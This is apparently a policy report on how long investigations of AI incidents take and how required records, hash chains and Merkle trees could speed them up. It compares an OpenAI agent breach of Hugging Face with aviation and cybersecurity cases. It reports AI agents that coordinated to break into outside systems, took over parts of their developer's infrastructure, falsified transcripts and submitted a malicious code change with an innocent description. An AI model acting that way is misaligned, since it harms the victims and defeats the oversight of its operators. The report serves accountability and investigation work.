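The investigators also couldn't run the main research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept outsiders from restarting an agent at the point where it joined the attack to see how often it would join again.

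The investigators also could not fully explain how the attack ended. Many of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators think an outside process probably shut many of them down, but they do not know what it was or why it ran. The attack may have lost its coordinators by chance, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. A log of what ended each run would settle the question, and OpenAI may well have one.

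The most important gap was in information about training. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily followed requests on the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

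OpenAI's technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication, describes the research model as trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. It also says that this training overlapped with the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If using the board helped agents complete their training tasks, training could have rewarded the behaviour that later caused the breach. Alternatively, the model could have worked out in July that other agents might help it.

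To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need transcripts from the training runs and the score each run received. They could then check whether agents that used the board scored better than agents that did not. OpenAI says it moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, so someone could in principle also retrain an earlier version without the board and compare the two.

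### Complaints about the terms

OpenAI had a lot of control over the inquiry. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the incidents in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The list left out three questions that METR had wanted any such inquiry to cover: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

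OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, except the general terms of the arrangement. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Their private report had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

Critics objected that three people with six days could not properly investigate an incident this large. They also found it hard to justify leaving out the later attack, in which agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some said the report wasn't independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could choose not to invite outsiders next time. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn once it was clear that their records began after the agents had started to coordinate.

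Wijk and colleagues write in their report that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew the report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their main claims and conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data than it had first planned.

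The critics are right that this falls well short of an accident investigation by a public body, which can demand evidence and publish without the company's permission. Still, the pressure the investigators describe would more easily affect a report's tone and emphasis than its count of the agents that joined the attack. The investigators also listed what they had not seen, and according to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI made no other redactions important to their conclusions. Readers can rely on the account of what the agents did more than on any impression it gives of why they did it.

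### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing 50 petabytes of data, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Fischer and Presta reported that OpenAI waited a month after the discovery to notify the government, which would mean detection took about 54 days and notification about 30.

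OpenAI could attribute the breach immediately because it found it in its own data. The evidence had survived, but it was hard to find among 50 petabytes. A program reading ten gigabytes a second would need 58 days to go through that much data once, so OpenAI must have used many machines or searched selectively. An index of which agents had reached outside systems would have made the search much smaller.

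The month before notification is harder to judge. OpenAI may have spent part of it confirming what the agent had done, which would count as analysis. But a company can tell a possible victim that it is still checking, as Hugging Face did in its first public notice. Sending the notification to a general public inbox risked further delay, because someone had to read the email and recognise that it was serious.

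Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, in events that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. More detailed logs would have done little to shorten that delay. The company needed a duty to disclose incidents, or at least a habit of doing so.

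### Anthropic's search through old tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three of the breaches by Claude models described earlier, which it had found by searching old test transcripts. It found the fourth only while gathering material for METR. Preparing for the outside inquiry made Anthropic look again at what it had left out, so the inquiry was useful before METR had analysed anything.

A Claude model also filed visa applications by mistake. As with the Medicare portal, attribution was simple because the evidence came from the developer's own transcripts, but detection was weak. The model filed applications in both May and August, so for at least two months either nobody had noticed the problem or nobody had fixed its cause.

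The analysis went less smoothly. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation, and it found no definitive root cause even though it could examine its own models and training data without asking anyone's permission. METR might also have failed to explain the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had included training in the investigation's scope. Access to training records lets investigators test explanations, but they may still not find one that passes.

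### Where the time went

| Stage | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About two days or less for Hugging Face; eight days until OpenAI's own alert | About 54 days | Three cases found in a search of past transcripts; a fourth found later |
| Attribution | A week for Hugging Face after it cut the agents off; about a day for OpenAI after its alert | None | None |
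| Access | Eight days from public disclosure to the agreement with METR; 17 more to nearly complete data | None for OpenAI, which held the data | None for Anthropic, which held the transcripts |
| Analysis | Hours for Hugging Face's first pass; 37 days from attribution to OpenAI's report | Possibly part of the month before notice | First explanation withdrawn; root cause unknown |
| Notification | Same day to Hugging Face; next day to the public | About 30 days | Public disclosure on 30 July |

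In the Hugging Face case, 46 days passed between the start of the break-in and the two reports. OpenAI's alert came after eight days, attribution took another day, and public disclosure took one more. The outside investigators then waited 25 days for nearly complete data, which left 11 days for the last round of analysis and for publication. About a week of that went to OpenAI's feedback and redactions and to the final edits.

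Getting access therefore took outsiders longer than any other stage, more than half of the total time. OpenAI's reluctance does not fully explain the delay. In early August the company said that gathering everything the investigators wanted would take substantial extra time, and they agreed to continue with what they had. OpenAI was also still working out which of its tens of thousands of agent runs mattered. Records linking each message to the agent that wrote it would have helped both sides.

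The eight days before OpenAI's alert were more damaging than the longer period when outsiders were waiting for transcripts. OpenAI had already stopped the tests by then, so the wait mainly delayed what others could learn. Before 19 July the tests were still running, and material left by the earlier attack helped a different group of agents regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server.

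## How much investigation time could required records save?

No published study appears to have measured how much time required development records save in an AI investigation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, described incident investigation and analysis as still immature in AI, and few inquiries since then have been open enough to time. Any estimate therefore has to be inferred from a few AI cases and from older fields. Those cases suggest that records can cut investigation time by more than half when investigators are waiting for evidence, but save almost no time when the people causing the delay already have it.

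A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could time two teams investigating the same staged incident, one with the developer's research log and one without.

### A simple model

The total time of an investigation is roughly the sum of its stages: detection, attribution, access, analysis and notification. Suppose that records affect a share *f* of that total and make it *s* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so:

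new time ÷ old time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

If records make half of an investigation four times as fast, the whole investigation takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625, of its original time. An 80-day investigation would take 50 days. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

| Share of the time that records affect | New total if that share is twice as fast | Four times as fast | Instant |
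|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.5% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 44% | 25% |

The share of an investigation that records affect matters at least as much as how much faster they make that share. Making three-quarters of an investigation twice as fast saves as much time as making half of it four times as fast. If records affect only a quarter of the work, even perfect records can't save more than a quarter of the time.

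The model assumes the stages follow one another. When two run side by side, speeding up the shorter one saves no time. It also assumes the investigation ends with an answer, which isn't always true.

In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators' report came out 46 days after the break-in began. The investigators spent 25 of those days waiting for nearly complete data, so *f* is about 0.54. If OpenAI had supplied the data four times as fast, the report could have come out about 19 days earlier.

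Better records had less potential to save time in the Medicare case. Detection took about 54 days and notification about 30. Better records could not have shortened the notification period, because OpenAI already knew about the access and had the evidence.

Records could therefore have affected at most 54 of the 84 days, or 64%. Making that part four times as fast would have reduced the total to about 44 days. But this assumes that OpenAI was searching its data the whole time, which is unlikely. If the search took only 14 of those 54 days, for example, making it four times as fast would have reduced the total only to 73.5 days.

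OpenAI had already preserved the evidence, so required records could have saved time only by including an index of the data. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify victims within three days of discovery would have cut the total to 57 days without any change to its records.

### Air France 447, before and after the recorders

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, lay on the seabed for nearly two years. Investigators had to work without them until they were recovered, so the case allows an unusually clear comparison between investigating with and without records.

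The investigators did have some evidence from 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted automatically in its last few minutes. By 5 June, France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, had established from these messages that the aircraft's speed measurements disagreed with one another, according to the press releases and chronology in the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. The agency published two interim reports that year, and the second included safety recommendations on flight recorders and aircraft certification. But the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) says that the information available before the recorders were recovered gave no hope of fully understanding the circumstances.

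Searchers found the wreckage on 3 April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and recovered the recorders on 2 and 3 May. The BEA began reading them on 13 May. Two weeks later it released data confirming that the aircraft had stalled (its wings had lost much of their lift), but it cautioned that it did not know why the aircraft had crashed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Recorders Outline Final Moments of AF447* (2011).

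By 29 July, 77 days after the readout began, the BEA could describe the crew's last minutes almost second by second. The speed readings had become inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls then mostly pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and neither had been trained to handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

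BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) sets out six steps that led to the crash. The BEA already had evidence of the first, the inconsistent airspeeds, from the automatic messages. It needed the recorders to establish the other five, which concern what the crew did or failed to recognise.

The investigation still took almost 14 months after the readout of the recorders began. The BEA dropped a draft recommendation about the stall warning from its July 2011 report because it thought it was premature. From September to December 2011, a group of specialists studied the human factors, such as how the pilots had understood their instruments and warnings. The final report came out on 5 July 2012.

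The investigation took 1,130 days, 701 of them before the BEA had both recorders. If searchers had found the recorders within a month and the later work had taken as long as it did, the final report would have come out after about 15 months instead of 37, a saving of nearly 60%. The actual saving would probably have been smaller, because the investigators did useful work during the search and would have had to do some of it anyway.

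The flight recorders had kept the data safe, but investigators took two years to get hold of them, so requiring airlines to record more would not have saved any of that time. AI investigators can face the same problem when a developer has complete transcripts on its servers but has not agreed to release them, a delay that only a duty to disclose would address.

Required records would probably save less time in AI investigations than flight recorders save in air crash investigations. Flight recorders store a standard set of measurements that investigators know how to read. Developers' logs follow no such standard, so people investigating an AI incident may still need weeks to understand how the records fit together, even if they get complete ones.

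### The missing record at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators were able to explain the mechanical failure early from the recovered wreckage, but an important factory record did not exist.

The door plug was found in a Portland neighbourhood two days after the blowout, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Travel Weekly's *Boeing blasted for failing to turn over records to investigators* reported that by February the NTSB was saying someone had probably failed to put back the bolts that held the plug in place. Investigators could tell that the bolts were missing without Boeing's paperwork.

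Investigators needed the removal record to find out when the bolts came out and why nobody replaced them. Boeing's rules required one whenever workers opened a door plug, but when the NTSB asked for documents showing who had done the work and when, Boeing said it could not find them. By 6 March, 61 days after the accident, investigators had used emails and text messages to place the work on two days in mid-September, according to OPB's *NTSB says Boeing is withholding key details about door plug* (2024).

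The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), confirms that nobody had created a record of the plug's removal. The NTSB rebuilt the timeline from messages, photographs, timecards, badge logs and interviews. The plug was open by the morning of 18 September 2023, and someone closed it on the evening of the 19th. A photograph sent at about 6.39 pm that day shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The NTSB never established who opened or closed it.

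A proper removal record would have given investigators the dates at once, and probably some names. But the final report is dated 24 June 2025, 536 days after the accident. Even if the missing record had held up investigators for all of the first 61 days, into March 2024, that would be only 11% of the time to the final report. Investigators were surely doing other work during those weeks, so the real saving would have been smaller.

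One record could not have settled most of what the investigation covered. The NTSB traced the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It found that the company had struggled for at least ten years to get workers to follow its parts-removal process. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when a record was necessary. Lawmakers who want developers to record training decisions might consider this, because staff who can't understand a duty to keep records will leave gaps in them.

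Besides saving investigators time, the missing record might have prevented the accident if someone had created and followed it. It would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required a quality inspection.

Boeing's existing records did help the investigators. A search of its production system in January 2024 found 62 documented openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018. From this, investigators learned early on how unusual the job was and that workers had filed the right paperwork on other occasions. An AI developer with a searchable log could check how often it had used a particular reward instead of relying on its staff's memory.

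### Records that disappeared

Boeing kept its production records for the life of each aircraft plus ten years, but that didn't help because nobody had created a record of the door plug work. Factory security cameras may well have captured the work, but Boeing kept the video for only 30 days. The accident happened 108 days after someone closed the plug, so even a 90-day retention rule would have been too short.

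A retention period for AI training records would likewise have to cover the gap between a decision and the harm it causes.

The flight's cockpit recording was also lost. The recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and the crew did not cut its power after the accident, as the airline's procedures required. By the time maintenance staff cut the power, the recorder had overwritten the flight. The NTSB therefore could not determine whether anything besides the noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other over the interphone.

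This gap may not have lengthened the investigation. When evidence no longer exists, investigators sometimes have to leave a question open and finish the report. A study that measured only how long investigations took could therefore suggest that missing records did no harm, or even saved time. It would also need to count the questions that investigators could not answer.

Overwritten cockpit recordings have hampered more than 20 NTSB investigations since October 2018. In 2002, the agency recommended requiring operators to switch off the recorders promptly after serious events, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only advised them to do so. A law passed in May 2024 takes a more dependable approach by requiring 25-hour cockpit recorders on new airliners and, within six years, on existing ones.

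If a duty to preserve AI records began only when a company recognised an incident, it would have the same weakness as the rule about cutting the power. Someone would have to realise what had happened and act before the system deleted the logs. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June 2026 but didn't recognise how serious they were, so automatic retention seems much safer.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

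Computer security is a closer comparison, because the evidence consists of logs and a company often controls access to them. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, examined one such case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers associated with China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that let users into their email, then read messages at 22 organisations, including the US State Department.

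The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023, before Microsoft did. Its security team had set up an alert based on a log that records when someone opens mailbox items. At the time, Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence, so victims without one could not have set up the same alert. The log saved time because the department already had access to it and an automatic rule was checking it.

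Microsoft had much less success finding the cause, and still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key when the Board reported about nine months later. In September 2023, the company had suggested that the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them long enough. In March 2024, it corrected this account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

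This case is difficult to express in the model because it has no final date from which to calculate a saving. Older logs might have led Microsoft to the answer in weeks, or they might have ruled out the crash-dump theory and left the company with no better one. Anthropic was in a similar position when it had to withdraw its first explanation of its models' breaches without finding a definitive cause.

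### What happened when the US government required logs

In memorandum M-21-31, issued in August 2021, the White House budget office told federal agencies which computer logs to collect and how long to keep them. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in storage that staff could search readily, then for another 18 months in cheaper storage. They also had to share logs with federal investigators on request.

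Agencies had two years to reach the most advanced logging level. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had not done so. Agencies cited staff shortages, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing threat information.

GAO's figures measure compliance, not how much faster investigations became at the agencies that complied, so even this unusually detailed mandate doesn't give a value for *s*. Based on these figures, an estimate for AI should probably allow for slow and partial compliance. Suppose a mandate would save 30 days per investigation at a developer that followed it fully, but only half of developers did so and the others saved nothing. The average saving would be 15 days.

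AI developers have some advantages over federal agencies. They employ many skilled engineers, and their training software already logs a great deal. But they run far more experiments, and they change their systems often enough that logging rules written a year ago may not cover their current agents.

### Which stages would become faster?

Taken together, these cases support a fairly confident ranking of the stages, though not precise percentages for each.

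| Stage | Likely saving from required records | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Small, unless someone checks the records promptly | Working alerts, or an index for later searches |
| Attribution | Moderate to large | Records that identify each agent, and contact between the victim and the developer |
| Access | Large | A duty to disclose the records to investigators |
| Analysis of what happened | Large | Complete, searchable records that match one another |
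| Analysis of why it happened | Uncertain | Written reasons, old checkpoints and further experiments |
| Notification | Close to none | A deadline, and staff willing to meet it |

It is easy to overestimate how reliably incidents are detected, because the logs often turn out to have contained a warning. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in commercial services, so the share could be different for misbehaving agents. Still, the figure suggests that many problems are found because a person notices something odd, even where there is plenty of monitoring.

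Investigators would get access to records much faster only if the law also set a deadline for handing them over. Without a deadline, investigators with a right to the records could still spend most of the time saved arguing about scope and redactions.

When investigators analyze why an incident happened, records mostly help them choose what to test first, as a written warning about Alder's speed bonus would. The retraining would take just as long with or without them.

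### When more records slow an investigation

Records also take time to collect, search and check. If this work takes a share *c* of the investigation's original length, the new length is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* + *c* of the original. In the 80-day example, good records saved 30 days. If investigators spent 30 extra days sorting through irrelevant material, they would lose that saving, and if they spent more, the investigation would take longer than it did before the mandate.

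This is most likely when a developer keeps everything but labels little of it. More monitoring can also slow down responders. Sidhu and colleagues note that staff have to sort through large numbers of alerts, and every false alarm takes time away from a real one.

Inaccurate entries create more work. Before anyone opened the Alaska Airlines door plug, a contractor recorded that he had replaced some damaged rivets nearby. Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The contractor had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day. The inspectors caught the error quickly because they could look at the rivets, but an investigator reading a research log two years later might have nothing to check it against.

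Investigators can start sooner if they receive the most urgent records first, rather than waiting for a complete archive. They usually need the transcripts of the agents involved, the model versions and a list of recent changes before they need millions of routine training measurements. A mandate could require developers to supply these urgent records within days and only to keep the rest available.

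### Faster warnings and faster explanations

A quick notice lets people limit the damage from an incident that may still be going on. They can replace stolen passwords, disconnect a system or check whether they have the same problem. A quick root cause analysis helps prevent the next incident. These benefits come at different times and often go to different people, so adding up the days saved can be misleading.

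The FAA issued an emergency directive on 6 January 2024, the day after the Alaska Airlines accident, and airlines began inspecting door plugs on other aircraft. The agency did this without waiting to learn who had opened the plug in Boeing's factory or why there was no record. Inspections could find loose or missing bolts, but to correct its training, Boeing needed to understand how its own process had failed. It revised the instructions and added training in June 2024, a year before the NTSB finished its report, so some of the benefit of an explanation can also come before the investigation ends.

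An investigation can also produce useful lessons without establishing who was responsible. Wei and Heim point out that learning and accountability are separate goals of incident reporting and often require opposite designs. The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations without knowing who had removed the bolts. That person's name would have mattered much more to a court deciding whether to blame a particular worker.

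The Australian government would have benefited from being notified in August 2026 instead of September, even if OpenAI could not yet say why its agent had entered the Medicare portal. Lawmakers who want both earlier notice and faster investigations need a notification deadline as well as record-keeping duties.

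## Can the records be trusted, and can anyone read them all?

Investigators can easily check that nobody has altered a record since a given date, but no similar check can show that the record was true when someone wrote it. To find out whether anything is missing, they need a second record to compare with the first. A large incident can also leave far more text than people can read. AI models can read it all, but people then have to catch their mistakes. Records will save much less time if investigators can't rely on them or search them.

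### How records go wrong

If an accurate March entry in Alder's research log would have embarrassed the developer, staff might have left it out, rewritten it after the customer's system failed, or falsely stated in March that nobody objected to the reward change. An AI agent that keeps its own log could do the same. In 2026, investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some of their transcripts.

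Many gaps in the records are accidental. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted. They estimated that restarts had erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a company loses an hour of its permission log while moving to new storage. An agent sent an email during that hour, and no surviving record shows whether anyone had authorised it. Zhao says the auditor should call the question undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. Otherwise the auditor might accuse someone of a violation that never happened.

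### Hashes and Merkle trees

The simplest protection against later changes is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents edits and deletions. However, an administrator, or an intruder with administrator access, may be able to switch the protection off. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

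Hashes make changes to records detectable, even when an administrator makes the changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or an entire dataset. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

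In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on preserving evidence from agent runs, traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. But a developer that controls the whole chain can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Checking one old entry against the latest hash is also slow, because the investigator has to work through all the entries in between.

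A Merkle tree makes that check much faster:

1. The developer hashes every entry in the log.
2. It puts the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair together, which halves their number.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.
4. It gives the root to an outside party, which records the date.
5. To prove later that an entry belongs to the log, the developer hands over the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The investigator combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root.

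A log of eight entries has three levels of pairs, so the proof needs three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

The investigator can check the March entry this way without seeing the others, which may contain trade secrets. Practical systems add some overhead. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of agents' actions, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees to cover billions of website identity certificates.

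These logs also support consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If a regulator and an investigator compare the roots they received, a developer can't show each of them a different history.

### Who should hold the root?

A developer that keeps the only copy of the root can rewrite the log and calculate a new root to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another paper on agent logs, makes a similar point about CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for cloud customers. CloudTrail protects its logs with hashes, but customers still have to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An AI developer would be in the same position after a serious incident.

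The outside party needs only the 32-byte root, which reveals nothing useful about the log's contents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, but accepts that a time-stamping service or a public log could do a similar job. These options differ mainly in whom everyone has to trust.

The timing of deposits matters more. A developer that deposits a root every quarter can rewrite up to three months of entries without detection. Daily deposits would total less than 12 kilobytes a year, so there is little reason to allow long gaps.

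Some evidence, such as the document store that an agent searches, keeps changing while the system is in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping dated copies, with a hash of each copy and a record of everyone who handled it. An investigator could still miss a document that someone added and removed between copies.

### Unchanged entries can still be false or missing

If an engineer falsely wrote in March that nobody had objected to Alder's new reward, the Merkle proof would confirm that the statement dates from March. The entry would still be useful because it shows what the developer claimed before it had an incident to explain. Investigators could compare it with emails and interviews to work out who was lying, which the proof can't establish.

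Hashes are no better at revealing omissions. In another of Zhao's examples, a company supplies an agent's log that passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, shows four. The gateway's record reveals the discrepancy but doesn't fully explain it. Someone may have dropped an entry from the agent's log, the agent may have sent an email outside its logged route, or a person may have used the same account.

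Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The test was small and is reported in a recent preprint, but its results are what one would expect, because a hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including false entries.

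One recorded violation can be enough to disprove a claim that an agent always followed a policy. To support the claim, an auditor also needs evidence that the records include every action. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that records written only by the audited party cannot provide that evidence, because they would look the same if that party had left out a violation.

For a research log, the second record could come from the scheduler, the program that assigns computing chips to jobs. If the scheduler shows 600 training runs and Alder's log describes 580, investigators have 20 runs to ask about. This comparison works only if the people who write the research log can't edit the scheduler's records.

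Approvals need similar care. An agent that builds training environments might note that a researcher approved each one. Zhao would want a separate system to record each approval and exactly what the researcher approved. Even that record wouldn't show whether the researcher understood what they were approving.

### Proving which data went into a model

Investigators may also want to know whether a developer's list of training data is accurate. Retraining the model to check would be very expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces the field to "proof of learning", in which a developer keeps evidence of how training progressed instead of only a hash of the finished model.

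*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test based on how a language model fits text unusually well for a short time after training on it. Given a series of checkpoints, a verifier can use this effect to check whether the claimed data appeared in roughly the claimed order. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the test has a serious weakness because a developer can add undeclared data and the declared data will still leave the expected signs.

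Zero-knowledge proofs are stronger in principle, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that works in two stages. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data, and the developer proves that its answers are correct. But training is long and partly random, which makes it much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs nearly a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and Marin's eight-billion-weight model is 800 times larger.

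Liu and Sharma's own method checks training without proving every calculation. At each update, a program records hashes of the data and the optimiser's state (the running figures that help determine the next update), along with a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after. These records form a signed chain, so the state at the end of one update must match the state at the start of the next. The program also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data and training method produce the recorded result.

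If these repeats were the only safeguard and covered 1% of updates, a developer would have a 99% chance of hiding one false update and about a 5% chance of hiding all of 300. In Liu and Sharma's tests at this 1% rate, the method caught added, removed and substituted text with near certainty when the amounts were large enough to poison a model. On a model with about two billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

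That model was the largest in their tests and much smaller than leading commercial models. The fast version also depends on a deliberately obscured program that checks the training from inside the developer's system. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or alter this program's behaviour, but a company facing a large lawsuit would have a strong reason to try. The method looks promising for academic and open models, but it would be too early to require it by law for the largest developers.

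Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used, not why it chose that data.

### Why investigators let AI models do the reading

Many of the agent transcripts from the Hugging Face breach were millions of tokens long. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one and nearly a hundred years of full-time work to read them all. By their last visit, Wijk and colleagues could process up to 400 million tokens a minute with OpenAI's models. At that rate, they could process all the transcripts once in about ten minutes.

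The investigators had AI models search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to get through. The investigators didn't have time to make much use of the final results from three of the twelve searches.

The models also made errors that people did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed a kind of misconduct that the investigators later discovered and then searched for specifically.

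The models also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a problem that was harder to spot. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the first model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model reviewed the case and suggested that the analysis might have made it sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

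The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. They found no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from a different company as a second reader would reduce this risk, though both models might still miss the same things.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. People didn't have that time, so the practical question is how to check a model's work.

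### Samples, indexes and common formats

Random samples can show how much is missing from a record. In their final check, the investigators traced all but one of 100 messages to an author. If the transcripts had lacked the author for 5% of messages, a result that good would have occurred only about 4% of the time. The test worked because the message board was a separate record from the transcripts.

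People can test an AI reader in a similar way by checking some of the entries it marked as irrelevant. If they read 300 of these at random and find nothing important, they can be about 95% confident that the model wrongly dismissed fewer than 1% of them. But 1% of a million entries is 10,000, and the cause of an incident could be in just one. Sampling is therefore much less reliable for finding a single decisive entry than for estimating how often something happens.

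Developers can make that search much easier by labelling records when they create them, for example by putting a timestamp on every action. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and the company said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times quickly enough. The investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw the time. They tested their method on about 139,000 actions with known times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

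An index should also list the model version, the run, the person or agent responsible and the outside systems involved. An investigator could then look up every run that used Alder's March reward, instead of having a model read everything and guess.

Common formats matter most when evidence comes from several companies. Sidhu and colleagues found that even basic fields can be ambiguous. The European Commission's incident template asks for an end date without saying whether this means the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Zhao notes that an international standard for AI system logs had reached its final-draft stage by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval. Common field names would let investigators reuse their search tools, though they won't make entries accurate.

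### What storage costs

Text takes little storage space. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each would take up roughly 16 gigabytes. A single checkpoint of a model with eight billion weights takes about the same space at two bytes per weight, and several times more if it includes everything needed to resume training. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone would take up two terabytes per checkpoint.

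A rule requiring developers to keep every checkpoint could therefore cost far more than one requiring them to keep every transcript. Marin keeps checkpoints at regular intervals and deletes temporary ones, which seems a sensible compromise. Developers could also keep a checkpoint from just before each major change to the data or reward, since investigators would need it to test whether the change mattered.

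Total costs depend heavily on what a company already stores. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte per month, keeping 50 petabytes, the amount OpenAI reviewed when it found the Medicare breach, would cost $6 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, but a small developer with similar duties might not. Companies could move older records to slower, cheaper storage, as long as the index stayed easy to search.

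### Privacy and pseudonyms

Research logs mostly concern the developer's own work, but customer transcripts can contain medical questions, business plans or private messages. Keeping them for years creates a serious risk if someone steals or misuses them. The same details may explain an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can make it harder to trace what happened.

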